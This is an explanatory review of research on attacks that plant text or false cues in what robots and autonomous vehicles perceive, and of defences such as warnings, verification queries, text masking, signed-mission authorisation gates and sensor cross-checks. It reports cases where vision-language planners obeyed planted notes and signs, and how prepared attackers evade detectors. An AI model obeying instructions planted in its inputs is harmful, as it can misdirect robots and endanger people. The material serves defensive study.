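A note with a friendly greeting never changed the result, so the content of the notes caused the errors. The averages depend on which notes the researchers chose. If every note had claimed false authority, GPT-4o's rate would have been 72% instead of 27%. The ten repetitions add little, because the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Each model therefore faced 180 different combinations rather than 1,800 independent trials.

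Ordinary labels failed completely here, but a sign declaring a roof safe diverted CHAI's drone in most runs. The difference is probably due to how much each operator left the model to decide. The sorting command already named the basket or gave a rule for choosing it, so a label added nothing. The drone's operator asked the model to judge which roof was safe, and the sign gave it a reason to choose one.

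More detailed commands didn't help either. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the operator only named the blue basket. When the operator spelled out the rule for fruit, vegetables and everything else, the notes worked 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, apparently because there was now a stated rule to replace.

Each plan included a short explanation, which mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. This does not fully support Samarakoon and colleagues' conclusion that the models knowingly deferred to the text, because the required format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so it could have been a justification of a choice already made. The mentions do show that the models could read the notes, and that the attacks did not depend on hidden or misread text.

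The researchers' percentages imply that Qwen followed about 90 notes and mentioned but rejected about 345, so it obeyed roughly a fifth of the notes it mentioned. This contradicts their argument that Qwen resisted only because it paid less attention to text, and also their claim that it obeyed every note it mentioned. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen did mention notes less often than the other two models, but it also rejected far more of those it mentioned. This result is hopeful because it means a model can report a sign's text without obeying it.

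### A warning, a second opinion and a mask

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the same notes. The simplest was a line in the model's instructions telling it to ignore any text in the scene. In two-stage verification, the same model received the picture, the command and its own plan in a fresh query, and had to confirm or correct the plan. In text masking, a program found lettering and covered it with a plain colour before the model received the picture.

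| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Reduction in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | – |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 75–100% |
| Two-stage verification | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% | 85–100% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The warning adds almost no overhead and removed most of the danger, but it left gaps that an attacker could find by trial and error. With the most detailed command, GPT-4o still followed two of the 20 notes every time. Two-stage verification has a design weakness because the second query includes the picture, and therefore the note, so a note that misleads the model once can mislead it again. Most of the remaining failures came from notes written as if they came from an authority.

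Masking worked perfectly in this experiment, where the task didn't require reading. A model can tell a banana from a carrot with every word covered. The researchers warn that masking could harm robots that have to read warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging or medicine labels. If every label is covered, a robot that fetches medicine can't be misled by a false one, but it can't find the right bottle either. In the terms used for cars, masking removes false alarms but makes the robot miss every genuine written cue.

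The same objection applies on the road, where stop signs also use text. Burbano and colleagues reject blanket text filters for this reason and mention that driverless cars already have trouble with road workers who direct traffic with hand-held signs.

Li and colleagues propose a more selective mask for smart glasses, which scores each piece of text for signs of manipulation and covers only the most suspicious parts. They also built a detector that looks for abnormal signals inside the model's vision encoder and weakens them. Both defenses reduced the success of the attacks in the team's own collection while largely preserving the glasses' usefulness. The scoring should work best on text that looks like an order to a machine. A false label on a medicine bottle contains no such order, so a filter would struggle to detect it from the wording alone.

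### Text in rooms and on screens

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, examined where an attacker should put the text. Their program tries different positions and angles for an object such as a whiteboard to find one that misleads the model but still looks natural. The models had to describe a scene, and the text was an instruction to describe something else, for example to call a suburban street a library. An attack succeeded if the model gave the false description, but not if it only reported that a board carried those words.

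A person placed the objects in real rooms and outdoors, following the program's directions. The attack succeeded in 55.8% of the pictures with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 pictures included blurred, darkened and otherwise altered copies, so they show far fewer separate scenes.

The team tried five defences. Four of them reduced the attack, but none came close to stopping it:

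| Defence | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Warning to ignore instructions in the picture | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Prompt designed against malicious pop-up windows | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Check for floating or oddly placed objects | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Check that the object looks consistent from several views | 50.9% | 50.4% |

The fifth was a detector that asked the model to output a code word if the picture contained instructions. It missed every attack and raised a false alarm on 13.9% of clean pictures. Li and Chen think the planted text overrode the detection instruction too. The same problem arises when a misled model is asked to check its own answer.

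The check across several views did little because a physical planted cue, such as a whiteboard on a wall, looks as consistent from every angle as a genuine sign does. The check can still expose text that someone has edited into a picture.

A warning cut successful attacks by at least 75% in the sorting task, but only by about a quarter to a third in the street-description task. The two experiments used different models as well as different tasks. A model that sorts fruit can ignore all writing, but one that describes a street has to read the signs and other text in it, so telling it to ignore text is a poor instruction. The sorting result is therefore weak evidence of how well a warning would protect a robot that reads as part of its job.

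Software agents that operate a computer from images of its screen have the same weakness. Li and Chen cite work from 2025 in which an instruction in a pop-up window led such an agent to click on the window. The pop-up defence in the table, which comes from that work, has the model look for injected instructions and disregard them before it starts the user's task. Attacks are easier on a screen than in a room because the text reaches the model sharp, straight and evenly lit. The harm also differs, because the agent clicks or types, whereas a robot moves.

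### Checking the action instead of the sign

All these defences try to stop the model from being misled. A system can also check the actions the model proposes, in case it has been misled. Liu and colleagues catalogued 61 defences and 58 attacks on robots and similar machines, and found that defences cluster at this late stage, where a plan becomes an action.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a hospital robot with orders to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera records a notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The model changes the plan. The new route is free of collisions and within the speed limit, so a safety check accepts it, although no one with authority has approved the new destination.

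In their design, the operator confirms a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time, then signs it cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The language model may propose any action, but a fixed program compares each proposal with the signed mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if the proposal passes both checks. Text from the camera counts as an observation and can't change the mission. If Station 101 really has closed, the robot has to stop and ask the operator for a new signed mission, so genuine notices cause delays.

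Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were physically safe but outside the mission, along with seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, as they had intended. The two gates together rejected all 11 and accepted the seven legitimate actions. The researchers then ran 240 attacks on two language models that acted as planners:

| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed it | Authorisation gate rejected |
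|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised after each reply | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised after each reply | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The perfect record of 109 out of 109 is less impressive because the researchers counted an attack only when the plan changed a protected part of the mission, which is what the gate checks. The test, which involved no robot or simulator, shows that the gate works as designed and that its decision doesn't depend on how easily the planner is misled.

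An early run also exposed the design's main weakness, which is that a gate of this kind can be no better than its list of permissions. The gate let a robot return to base on an attacker's suggestion because the mission left out the condition that the battery had to be low. After the researchers added that condition, the gate rejected the same action.

None of these three teams reports a test in which the attacker adapted the text to the defence. Samarakoon and colleagues used fixed notes and left optimised ones to future work, and Li and Chen measured the same attack with and without each defence. In the AuthGuard-R tests, a second language model revised the attack text using the planner's replies, but the revisions were meant to mislead the planner, not to get past the gate. The 100% figure for masking therefore applies to plain printed notes. Someone who knew about the mask could look for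 lettering that the text-finding program misses and the model still reads.

Chepuri and Srivastava offer a proof instead of a test for an attacker who knows everything about the gate. They prove that even an attacker who fully controls the planner can't get an action outside the mission accepted without forging a signature or breaking the underlying cryptography. The proof assumes that the mission is correct, that the system translates each action faithfully and that the robot's estimate of its own position is right. Burbano and colleagues suggest that mathematical guarantees against adversarial patches might also extend to planted text, but they haven't built such a defence.

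Authorisation works better for a hospital delivery robot, which has one operator and a short list of destinations, than for a car. A car has to obey signs, police officers and road workers unknown to its owner, and no signed mission could list them all in advance. Burbano and colleagues make this objection to authentication in general, and argue that a machine must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. But that judgement would then depend on the kind of model that generated a command for a robot car to drive at an obstacle. An authorisation check also cannot easily block a command to stop, so false warnings can still halt a robot.

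A signed mission also gives little protection against text that states a false fact instead of giving an order. In CHAI, the drone's mission was to land somewhere safe, and the sign on the debris-covered roof gave it false information about which roof was safe without changing that mission. An authorisation gate that permitted both roofs would have accepted the landing. Only other evidence about the roof, such as a measurement of the debris, could have shown that the sign was wrong.

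## Cross-checks between sensors

A lidar, a radar or a second camera could have measured the debris on that roof. Self-driving cars often carry all three kinds of sensor because each works in conditions where another does badly. These sensors can also be used to test a cue, but only if the second sensor measures something the attacker hasn't also faked and the software registers the disagreement instead of blending the conflicting readings.

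### What each sensor measures and how fusion joins them

A camera records colour and brightness across its field of view. It can read a sign, which a lidar or radar can't, but a single image doesn't measure distance directly, and darkness degrades it. Each returning lidar pulse gives the position of one point on a surface, and together these points form a *point cloud*. Radar still measures distance and speed in fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. Many car radars can't measure an object's height, although Khan and colleagues note that newer "4D" models can.

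Engineers combine these measurements early or late. In early fusion, software lays the raw lidar points over the camera image and passes both to one neural network. The network can learn from faint evidence that neither sensor would reveal alone, but the method needs a lot of computing power and exactly aligned sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own recognition model, and the software matches their detections. It projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image, then divides the area where it overlaps the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object.

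Late fusion suits cross-checks better because it keeps two separate lists that can contradict each other. It is also common. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, and found that both used hand-written rules to match detections.

### What to do when two sensors disagree

Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't. Software built for accuracy may accept the reading with the higher confidence. This works well for accidental errors, which often have low confidence, but a planted cue can produce a wrong detection with high confidence, which makes the software more likely to accept it.

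Two simpler rules show what is at stake in an example with invented numbers. Each of the two sensors misses 2% of real pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 0.04% | about 2% |
| Both must agree | about 4% | 0.01% |

If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, misses are rare. An attacker can then make a false obstacle appear by fooling one sensor, but has to fool both to hide a real one. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms rare, but an attacker can then hide an obstacle by fooling just one sensor and has to fool both only to make one appear. The Tesla that slowed for a projected figure behaved as if it followed the first rule. Two sensors that disagree can't produce a majority, so outvoting one false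 sensor takes three.

A cross-check designed for security includes a specific response to disagreement between sensors, so the system can act before determining which sensor is correct.

### A check on a pedestrian made of light

A hypothetical car is travelling at 50 km/h at night towards a figure projected onto the road, like the one Nassi and colleagues used. Its lidar is two metres above the road and completes ten scans a second. Its camera reports a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 20 metres ahead.

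The check starts by predicting how many lidar pulses should reflect back from a person of that size at that distance. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.5 degrees apart vertically, about 70 should return.

The *residual* is the gap between the prediction and the measurement. A good residual here is the share of the 70 pulses that come back from clearly behind the reported position. Such a pulse has passed through the space where the person is supposed to be, so nothing solid blocked it there. A pulse that never returns is weaker evidence that the space is empty, because dark or wet clothing can absorb it.

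The projected figure lies flat on the road. The lowest seven pulses hit the road too close to its feet to be useful. The next 42 pass through the space a real body would fill and hit the road 3 to 27 metres beyond it. The top 21 would hit the road so far away, and at such a shallow angle, that the lidar may receive nothing back. The residual is 42 out of 70, or 0.6. With a real person, perhaps four pulses would pass beside an arm or between the legs, for a residual of about 0.06.

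The designer then needs a threshold, which should come from recordings of real people. If only one scan in a thousand of a real person gives a residual above 0.4, the designer could set the threshold there. A lower threshold would expose more phantoms but also reject more real people, and hitting a person is far worse than reacting to a phantom.

*Persistence* guards against a single bad scan. Requiring three scans in a row above the threshold takes 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels about four metres. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes roughly another 14 metres, so the car can still stop within the 20 metres. However, the same error can affect all three scans. If the camera has misjudged the distance and the person is really 25 metres away, every pulse in every scan will come back from behind the reported position. The check should therefore look for the person at other distances in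 the same direction before it classifies the space as empty. Pulses from a real body return from nearly the same distance, while those from the road are spread over many metres.

The last choice is the *fallback*. The car can brake gently during the three scans. If the residual stays high, it can continue at reduced speed without an emergency stop. If mud covers the lidar and almost no pulses return from anywhere, the check cannot work, and the car should brake for the pedestrian based on the camera alone.

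### Why the check passes a false sign on a real board

If someone bolts a forged stop sign to a post, the camera detects a stop sign, and the check predicts a flat plate about 75 centimetres across, at the usual height, with empty space around it. The lidar measures exactly that, so the residual is close to zero. No threshold or number of scans will expose the forgery, because the prediction describes any plate of that size, including the forged one.

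Passing the test should not raise the car's confidence in the sign either, because genuine signs and forged plates pass equally often. Software that raises its confidence whenever two sensors agree would become more confident in a forgery that passed.

The check does catch less careful forgeries. A stop sign inside a video advertisement has no edge for the lidar to measure, because the screen continues on all sides. When a sign is projected onto a tree, the lidar measures the depth of the tree. The lidar's resolution limits what else it can detect. With the pulse spacing above, only about 21 pulses hit a stop sign 30 metres away, too few to distinguish an octagon from a square. Road signs have a reflective coating, so the strength of the returning light can expose a paper poster, but a forger can buy reflective sheeting.

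Depth data doesn't help much against a hiding attack on a sign. When stickers stop the camera's model from recognising a stop sign, the lidar still records the plate, but many roadside plates aren't stop signs, so detecting a plate isn't enough to identify one.

### An object that two recognition models miss

Cao and colleagues tried to design a solid obstacle that both the camera and the lidar would miss, although such an object affects every sensor and should be easy to detect. They started from a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and shifted points on its surface by a few centimetres. Changing the shape alters both the camera image and the lidar point cloud, so a single object could affect both recognition models. The researchers had full knowledge of those models and counted a success only if neither detected the object. Such an object would defeat any rule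 for matching the two sensors' lists of detections, because it would appear on neither list.

The researchers digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded traffic scenes, seven metres ahead of the car. Both models missed the altered cones and benches in every scene, and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the models used. The models had detected all the unaltered versions. Random dents of about the same size worked only 8% of the time, so the attack depended on searching for an effective shape, not just on damaging the object. Toy cars made for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

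The physical tests were smaller. On a real road, a car's lidar recorded a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in 108 scans, and the lidar model detected it in one. It detected a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. The team no longer had access to that car when it wanted to test the camera too, so it printed a specially shaped cone at about one-seventh scale and put it on a miniature road. Both models missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, but detected a normal cone at 19. At full scale, those positions are about three metres from the car. According to the paper, a car needs seven metres to stop from 25 mph, so the miniature test provides little evidence about detection at the distances that matter.

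In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal one in all 100. The runs differed only slightly, so they amount to repeats of one scenario.

The lidar measured the cone correctly, but the recognition model didn't identify the points as an obstacle. A cross-check that compares only the two sensors' lists of detections finds no disagreement, because the cone is missing from both. A cruder test on the raw points, such as whether anything solid rises more than 30 centimetres above the lane, would not depend on recognising a cone. However, it would also react to tall grass and spray, which the recognition model is partly meant to filter out.

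Cao and colleagues tried smoothing the sensor data and retraining the camera model on altered objects. At best, these defenses still left the attack working 66% and 69% of the time. They also suggest adding radar, but warn that an object's shape affects radar echoes too. An independent emergency brake might stop the car, but they note that such brakes often fail and that a car behind may not stop in time.

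### False points in line with a real car

An attacker with a laser can add points to a lidar's point cloud without placing any object on the road. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) first tested the obvious attack, a cluster of false points in empty space ahead of the car. Three of the four fusion systems accepted the false object less than 5% of the time, because the camera showed nothing there. The fourth was much easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

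The researchers then placed the false points directly behind or in front of a real car, as seen from the victim. A camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so the car behind a box in the image could be anywhere in a long pyramid of space, called a *frustum*. False points inside the frustum are therefore consistent with the camera image. In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 lidar points, but twenty false points about seven metres behind it were enough to make the system report the car at the false position.

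This attack exploits the tolerance that the pedestrian check needed. A system that allows for errors in the camera's distance estimate will accept any distance along the same line of sight. Apparent size is a weak safeguard because a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres looks as wide as a 2.3-metre-wide vehicle at 32 metres, and some lorries are wider than that. A radar would measure the distance separately.

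In more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven recognition systems, four of which used sensor fusion, nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away was vulnerable to a false detection. A car counted as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of false points worked, so the result applies to an attacker who always finds the best setting. In physical tests, the team placed false points at chosen distances behind a car, but it did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving.

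CARLO, a check designed to defend lidar, creates a new weakness. It rejects a detected object if many pulses seem to pass through the object, much as the pedestrian check does. An attacker can therefore make it reject a real car by adding false points behind the car. With no more than 200 random points, this worked over 40% of the time at 50 metres. A check that can overrule a detection gives attackers a way to hide real objects, which is a reason to brake gently as the fallback instead of ignoring the object.

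### What changed with newer lidars

Most of this early work used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires in a regular pattern that an attacker can predict. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars to find out whether the attacks worked on other models. With improved equipment, they could inject more than 6,000 points, in the shape of a car or a person, into the VLP-16's point cloud from up to ten metres away. The VLP-16 was the only model on which they could choose the shape.

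Manufacturers added two features to newer lidars to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. *Timing randomisation* varies the moment at which each pulse leaves. Light travels about three metres in 10 nanoseconds, and a pulse has to go out and back, so an attacker who misjudges the moment by 10 nanoseconds misplaces a point by about 1.5 metres. In the five randomised lidars that the team measured, the typical error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. With *pulse fingerprinting*, the lidar sends pulses in a pattern, probably pairs with a particular gap, and discards returns that don't match.

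The researchers estimated the effect on recognition by adding false points with these errors to a recorded traffic scene. Five recognition models detected the false car 80% to 100% of the time without randomisation, but their average detection rates fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

The protection depended heavily on the model's training. One design still reported the false car every time when trained on one public driving dataset, but only 10% of the time when trained on Apollo's private data. The vulnerable version reported a vehicle from as few as ten points. That sensitivity should help it detect distant or half-hidden cars, but it also leads the model to mistake scattered false points for a car.

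Fingerprinting at its present complexity reduced the success of injected points by only 3% on average. More complex patterns need more laser power, but eye safety restricts how much can be used.

Hiding attacks survived the change better. By firing pulses at random and at a high rate, an attacker can replace the real points in part of the scene with noise, without predicting anything. Sato and colleagues removed enough points this way to cover five cars. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried the attack on a test road against a car approaching at 60 km/h. Earlier tests on moving vehicles had reached 5 km/h at most. The roadside device tracked the car's lidar from 110 metres away and kept an obstacle hidden at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its stopping distance. A version for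 lidars with fingerprinting succeeded every time down to 40 metres. In a separate test, a vehicle driven by Autoware failed to detect a mock parked car and crashed into it.

These are system-level results from real vehicles, which are rare in this field. The attack required a straight, flat road, a lidar at a known height and a purpose-built aiming device, so it takes far more preparation and equipment than putting up a poster. It affects only the lidar, so a camera would still record the parked car, and a car that brakes on one sensor's evidence could stop.

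Detecting this kind of jamming should be easier than undoing it, since it turns a whole sector of the scene to noise at once. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), nothing in the finished point cloud distinguishes a false point from a real one. The paper's method instead uses the full recorded shape of the returning light, from which the lidar normally keeps only a distance.

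Many vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves by matching each scan to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) misled this process with moving patterns of false points, then compared the vehicle's movement as estimated from lidar with estimates from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The comparison detected the attack and reduced the position error. Inertial sensors are a useful check here because they sit inside the vehicle, where the laser can't reach them, although their errors grow with time.

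Attacks on two sensors at once are still mostly theoretical. Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar points, only in simulation, and produced a phantom object supported by data from both sensors. An attacker on a real road would have to keep the two signals aligned on a moving car.

### Stripes that spoil a depth measurement

A pair of cameras costs less than a lidar and also measures depth. It could expose a pedestrian projected on the road, because the depth of the picture would match the road surface. Stereo cameras work by finding the same detail in two images taken side by side. The closer the object, the more the detail shifts between them:

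distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

Suppose two cameras sit 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and view an object 15 metres away. The object appears shifted by 20 pixels between the two images. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left image matches the same stripe in the right image at a shift of 20 pixels, but it matches the neighbouring stripes equally well. Those matches give a shift of 10 pixels, which would mean a distance of 30 metres, or 30 pixels, which would mean 10 metres.

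Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi showed that this ambiguity affects both traditional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, they projected a simple checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small patch could be enough. An attacker could also make an obstacle appear farther away, which would delay braking.

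Rampazzi stresses that fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. The announcement gives no error rates, and the full study is due at a conference in November 2026, so it is unclear how often an ordinary fence would cause errors. Earlier results suggest that the type of pattern matters. In the patch tests of *DepthVanish* (2025), plain repetition alone barely changed the measured depth, while purpose-made patterns changed it more. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), which included tests on a vehicle with industrial stereo cameras, reports an error above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 even in poor light, where older attacks scored close to 0.

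The Florida team's fix for traditional algorithms is a software change that recognises a repeating pattern and stops the system from selecting a wrong match. For AI models, the team changed the model instead of adding more striped examples to the training data.

A cross-check should use a second sensor that fails for different reasons from the first. Both cameras in a stereo pair record the stripes accurately, and the error arises when the software compares their images, so a third camera beside them could run into the same ambiguity. A lidar times each pulse separately, so it doesn't need to match stripes between images.

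### Which sensors the makers chose

Tesla has tried both ways of resolving a disagreement between camera and radar. In September 2016 it announced in a blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot*, that radar could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. Tesla made this change because radar works through rain, fog and dust. The problem was false alarms, because a metal sign above a rising road can look on radar like an obstacle in the lane.

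Tesla's solution was to have its cars learn exceptions. The cars recorded where the radar would have made them brake and compared this with what the driver did. When several cars had passed an object safely, the system added the object and its position to a list of harmless objects. Braking would begin gently and reach full force only at about 99.99% certainty of a collision. The list checks the radar against other drivers' experience, but an exception could also keep a car from braking when it should. For example, if a lorry stops beneath a listed sign, a radar that can't measure height may have trouble separating the two echoes.

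In May 2021 Tesla began delivering cars without radar in North America. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly asked which sensor a car should rely on when radar and vision disagree. He argued that vision was much more precise, so Tesla would do better to improve it than to combine the two. In 2025 he extended the argument to lidar and said conflicts between sensors made cars less safe.

Musk's question is fair, and a bad answer does cause harm, as when radar makes a car brake repeatedly for bridges. But removing the second sensor eliminates only the disagreement, not the camera's errors, and the car loses one way of detecting them. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that some of Tesla's engineers had opposed the removal because they feared errors when rain or bright sunlight obscured the cameras.

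Most robotaxi companies have kept several kinds of sensor. Sato and colleagues, who studied nine lidars, describe lidar as standard in almost all recent robotaxi services. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo gave lower cost as one reason for the cut, but kept all three kinds of sensor so that they could compensate for one another in bad weather. Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in 2025, relies on cameras. Someone who projects a pedestrian onto the road therefore has to deceive only the cameras in a Tesla, but may also have to deceive the lidar and radar in a Waymo car. With a well-made planted stop sign, deceiving the cameras is enough in either car.

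## Checks against time, context, maps and verified senders

Lidar and radar can't show whether a stop sign is official, but a car can use other evidence. It can judge whether the sign belongs where it stands, compare the current image with earlier ones, look the sign up on a map, or receive the same instruction by radio from the road authority. Each check relies on something that may be hard for someone putting up a fake sign to change. But each can also reject a genuine sign or object that looks unusual.

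### A committee that examines the picture

Nassi and colleagues designed a detector called GhostBusters to expose projected and displayed signs like those that had fooled the Tesla. It uses only the camera. The researchers argue that a sign recogniser accepts a projection because its training pictures included no projections labelled as fake. They trained four small networks to make that distinction, each from different information:

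- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign would plausibly stand there.
- The surface network receives only the sign, and looks for bricks, leaves or other textures showing through it.
- The light network receives the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one.
- The depth network receives the movement of each part of the picture between frames. Near things shift more than distant ones as the car moves, which gives a rough idea of depth without a lidar.

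Another network combines their results. The researchers filmed real signs on city streets at night, then drove past signs they had projected onto nine different surfaces. In a test on 5,108 pictures, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs. A single network set to the same false-alarm rate caught 97.6% and missed four times as many. GhostBusters took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so it barely lengthens the confirmation delay.

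A perfect score on a few thousand pictures doesn't rule out errors on the road. Even if all the test pictures had shown real signs, a system that wrongly rejects one real sign in 1,700 would have had a 5% chance of making no mistakes. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day would reject a real one about every eight or nine days.

The committee is harder to fool than one network because a change that helps against one member may do nothing against another. A single network might rely mostly on brightness, in which case an attacker would only have to imitate brightness. If an attacker adjusts the projected picture to fool the committee's surface network, the context network's input stays the same because that input excludes the sign. The attacker also needs a smooth surface, and few smooth surfaces stand where a road sign would. The projection has to be bright enough that headlamps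 don't wash it out, but it then gives off too much light. The researchers tried eight attack methods with full knowledge of the models, and the committee was more accurate than its individual members by more than 50% on average.

But most of these clues apply only to projections. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes phantom signs hidden in printed advertisements, which have a smooth surface and give off no light of their own. Only the surroundings would be likely to expose such a sign, and a forger can get those right too by putting a full-size poster on a post at a junction. The context network could also reject genuine signs, such as a temporary sign on a trailer in a closed lane, because it learned where signs usually stand from ordinary streets.

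### Whether an object moves like what it appears to be

An attacker who controls how something looks may not control how it moves. Man, Muller and colleagues used this in *That Person Moves Like A Car* to defend against attacks that make a camera mistake the car ahead for a pedestrian. Such a mistake could cause an emergency stop on a motorway.

PercepGuard checks an object's label using the boxes that the tracker has drawn around the object over several frames, not the image itself. Each box is described by its position, height and width. A network trained on such sequences predicts the type of object, and the system raises an alarm if this differs from the recognition model's label. For example, a pedestrian's box is usually narrow and near the edge of the picture, while the car ahead has a wider box that stays near the centre.

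On recorded drives, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for about 5% of normal objects. Its detection rate depended on what the attacker knew and could alter:

| Attacker | Data | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the check, largest patch | Recorded drives | 100% |
| Aware of the check, largest patch | Recorded drives | 85.7% |
| Aware, able to alter over half the picture | Recorded drives | 42.4% |
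| Aware, but the check also uses speed data | Simulation | 99.4% |
| Aware, and also falsifies the car's own speed | Simulation | 85.3% |
| Aware, and falsifies lidar data as well | Simulation | 72.7% |

An attacker who knows about the check has to change the shape of the boxes as well as the label. Speed data makes this much harder, because a pedestrian can't stay a few metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. Falsifying the car's own speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle, which a planted cue doesn't provide. In physical trials using a projector or a screen on the back of a vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

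The 5% false-alarm rate limits how a car can respond to an alarm. If one tracked object in 100,000 were part of an attack, there would be about 5,000 false alarms for every real one. A car that ignored an object after each alarm would create far more danger than it removed. It could instead check another sensor or slow down gently.

Other groups got weaker results from PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it with 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781, where 1 would mean no missed attacks or false alarms. The group was promoting its own defence, which scored slightly higher. An attack that doesn't change the label can avoid the check almost completely. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attack shifted the boxes slightly to mislead the car about where another vehicle was heading,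 and PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 scenes.

### When the attacker prepares for the check

Drones that follow a person provided a harder test. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the box its tracker draws around the person the same size in the picture. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that made the tracker draw a smaller box, so the drone moved closer. The attack also worked on consumer drones, some of which the team captured or crashed.

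In a separate test on recorded video, the researchers used two versions of the pattern, one designed to evade consistency checks and one made without considering them. They tested both against PercepGuard and against VOGUES, a check that compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and examines how the person's body moves. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
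|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the evasive attack. Making it more sensitive would therefore catch more attacks but also stop the drone from following people who are carrying ordinary umbrellas. Evasion did little to weaken the attack, since the pattern's effect on the tracker fell by about ten percentage points at most and sometimes rose.

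The comparison is somewhat unfair to both checks. PercepGuard was designed to detect wrong labels, but the drone still labelled what it was following as a person. The team also had to adapt VOGUES to a tracker that follows one object, and rebuild an unreleased part of it. Still, the drop from 60.7% to 2.8% shows why a detection rate measured against an unprepared attacker is a poor guide to security.

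Later designs use more evidence. Yu, Li and colleagues, in *PhySense*, combine several kinds of reasoning to detect a wrong label and correct it. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) connects appearance and motion more closely. One part of its network estimates the probability of each type of object from appearance, and another does so from motion. The system then measures how far the two estimates differ:

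conflict = *D*(motion ‖ appearance) + *D*(appearance ‖ motion)

Here *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose motion gives a 90% chance that an object is a car and a 10% chance that it is a person. If appearance gives 80% and 20%, the conflict is about 0.08, below the paper's threshold of 0.2, and the system keeps the label based on appearance. If appearance gives 10% and 90%, the conflict is about 3.5, and the system uses the label based on motion.

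In tests that added simulated attacks to recorded drives, this system restored the correct label for 92.1% of misread objects. It restored 72.4% against the most effective of three attacks by an opponent with full knowledge of the system. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms below 5%, and the check took 15 to 19 milliseconds per frame. Sharp braking by a normal vehicle briefly raised the conflict to about the threshold. Cyclists and pedestrians were harder to distinguish from attacks than buses and lorries because they move less predictably. This is a serious weakness in a system that can replace labels, because the car must not relabel a real pedestrian who moves oddly.

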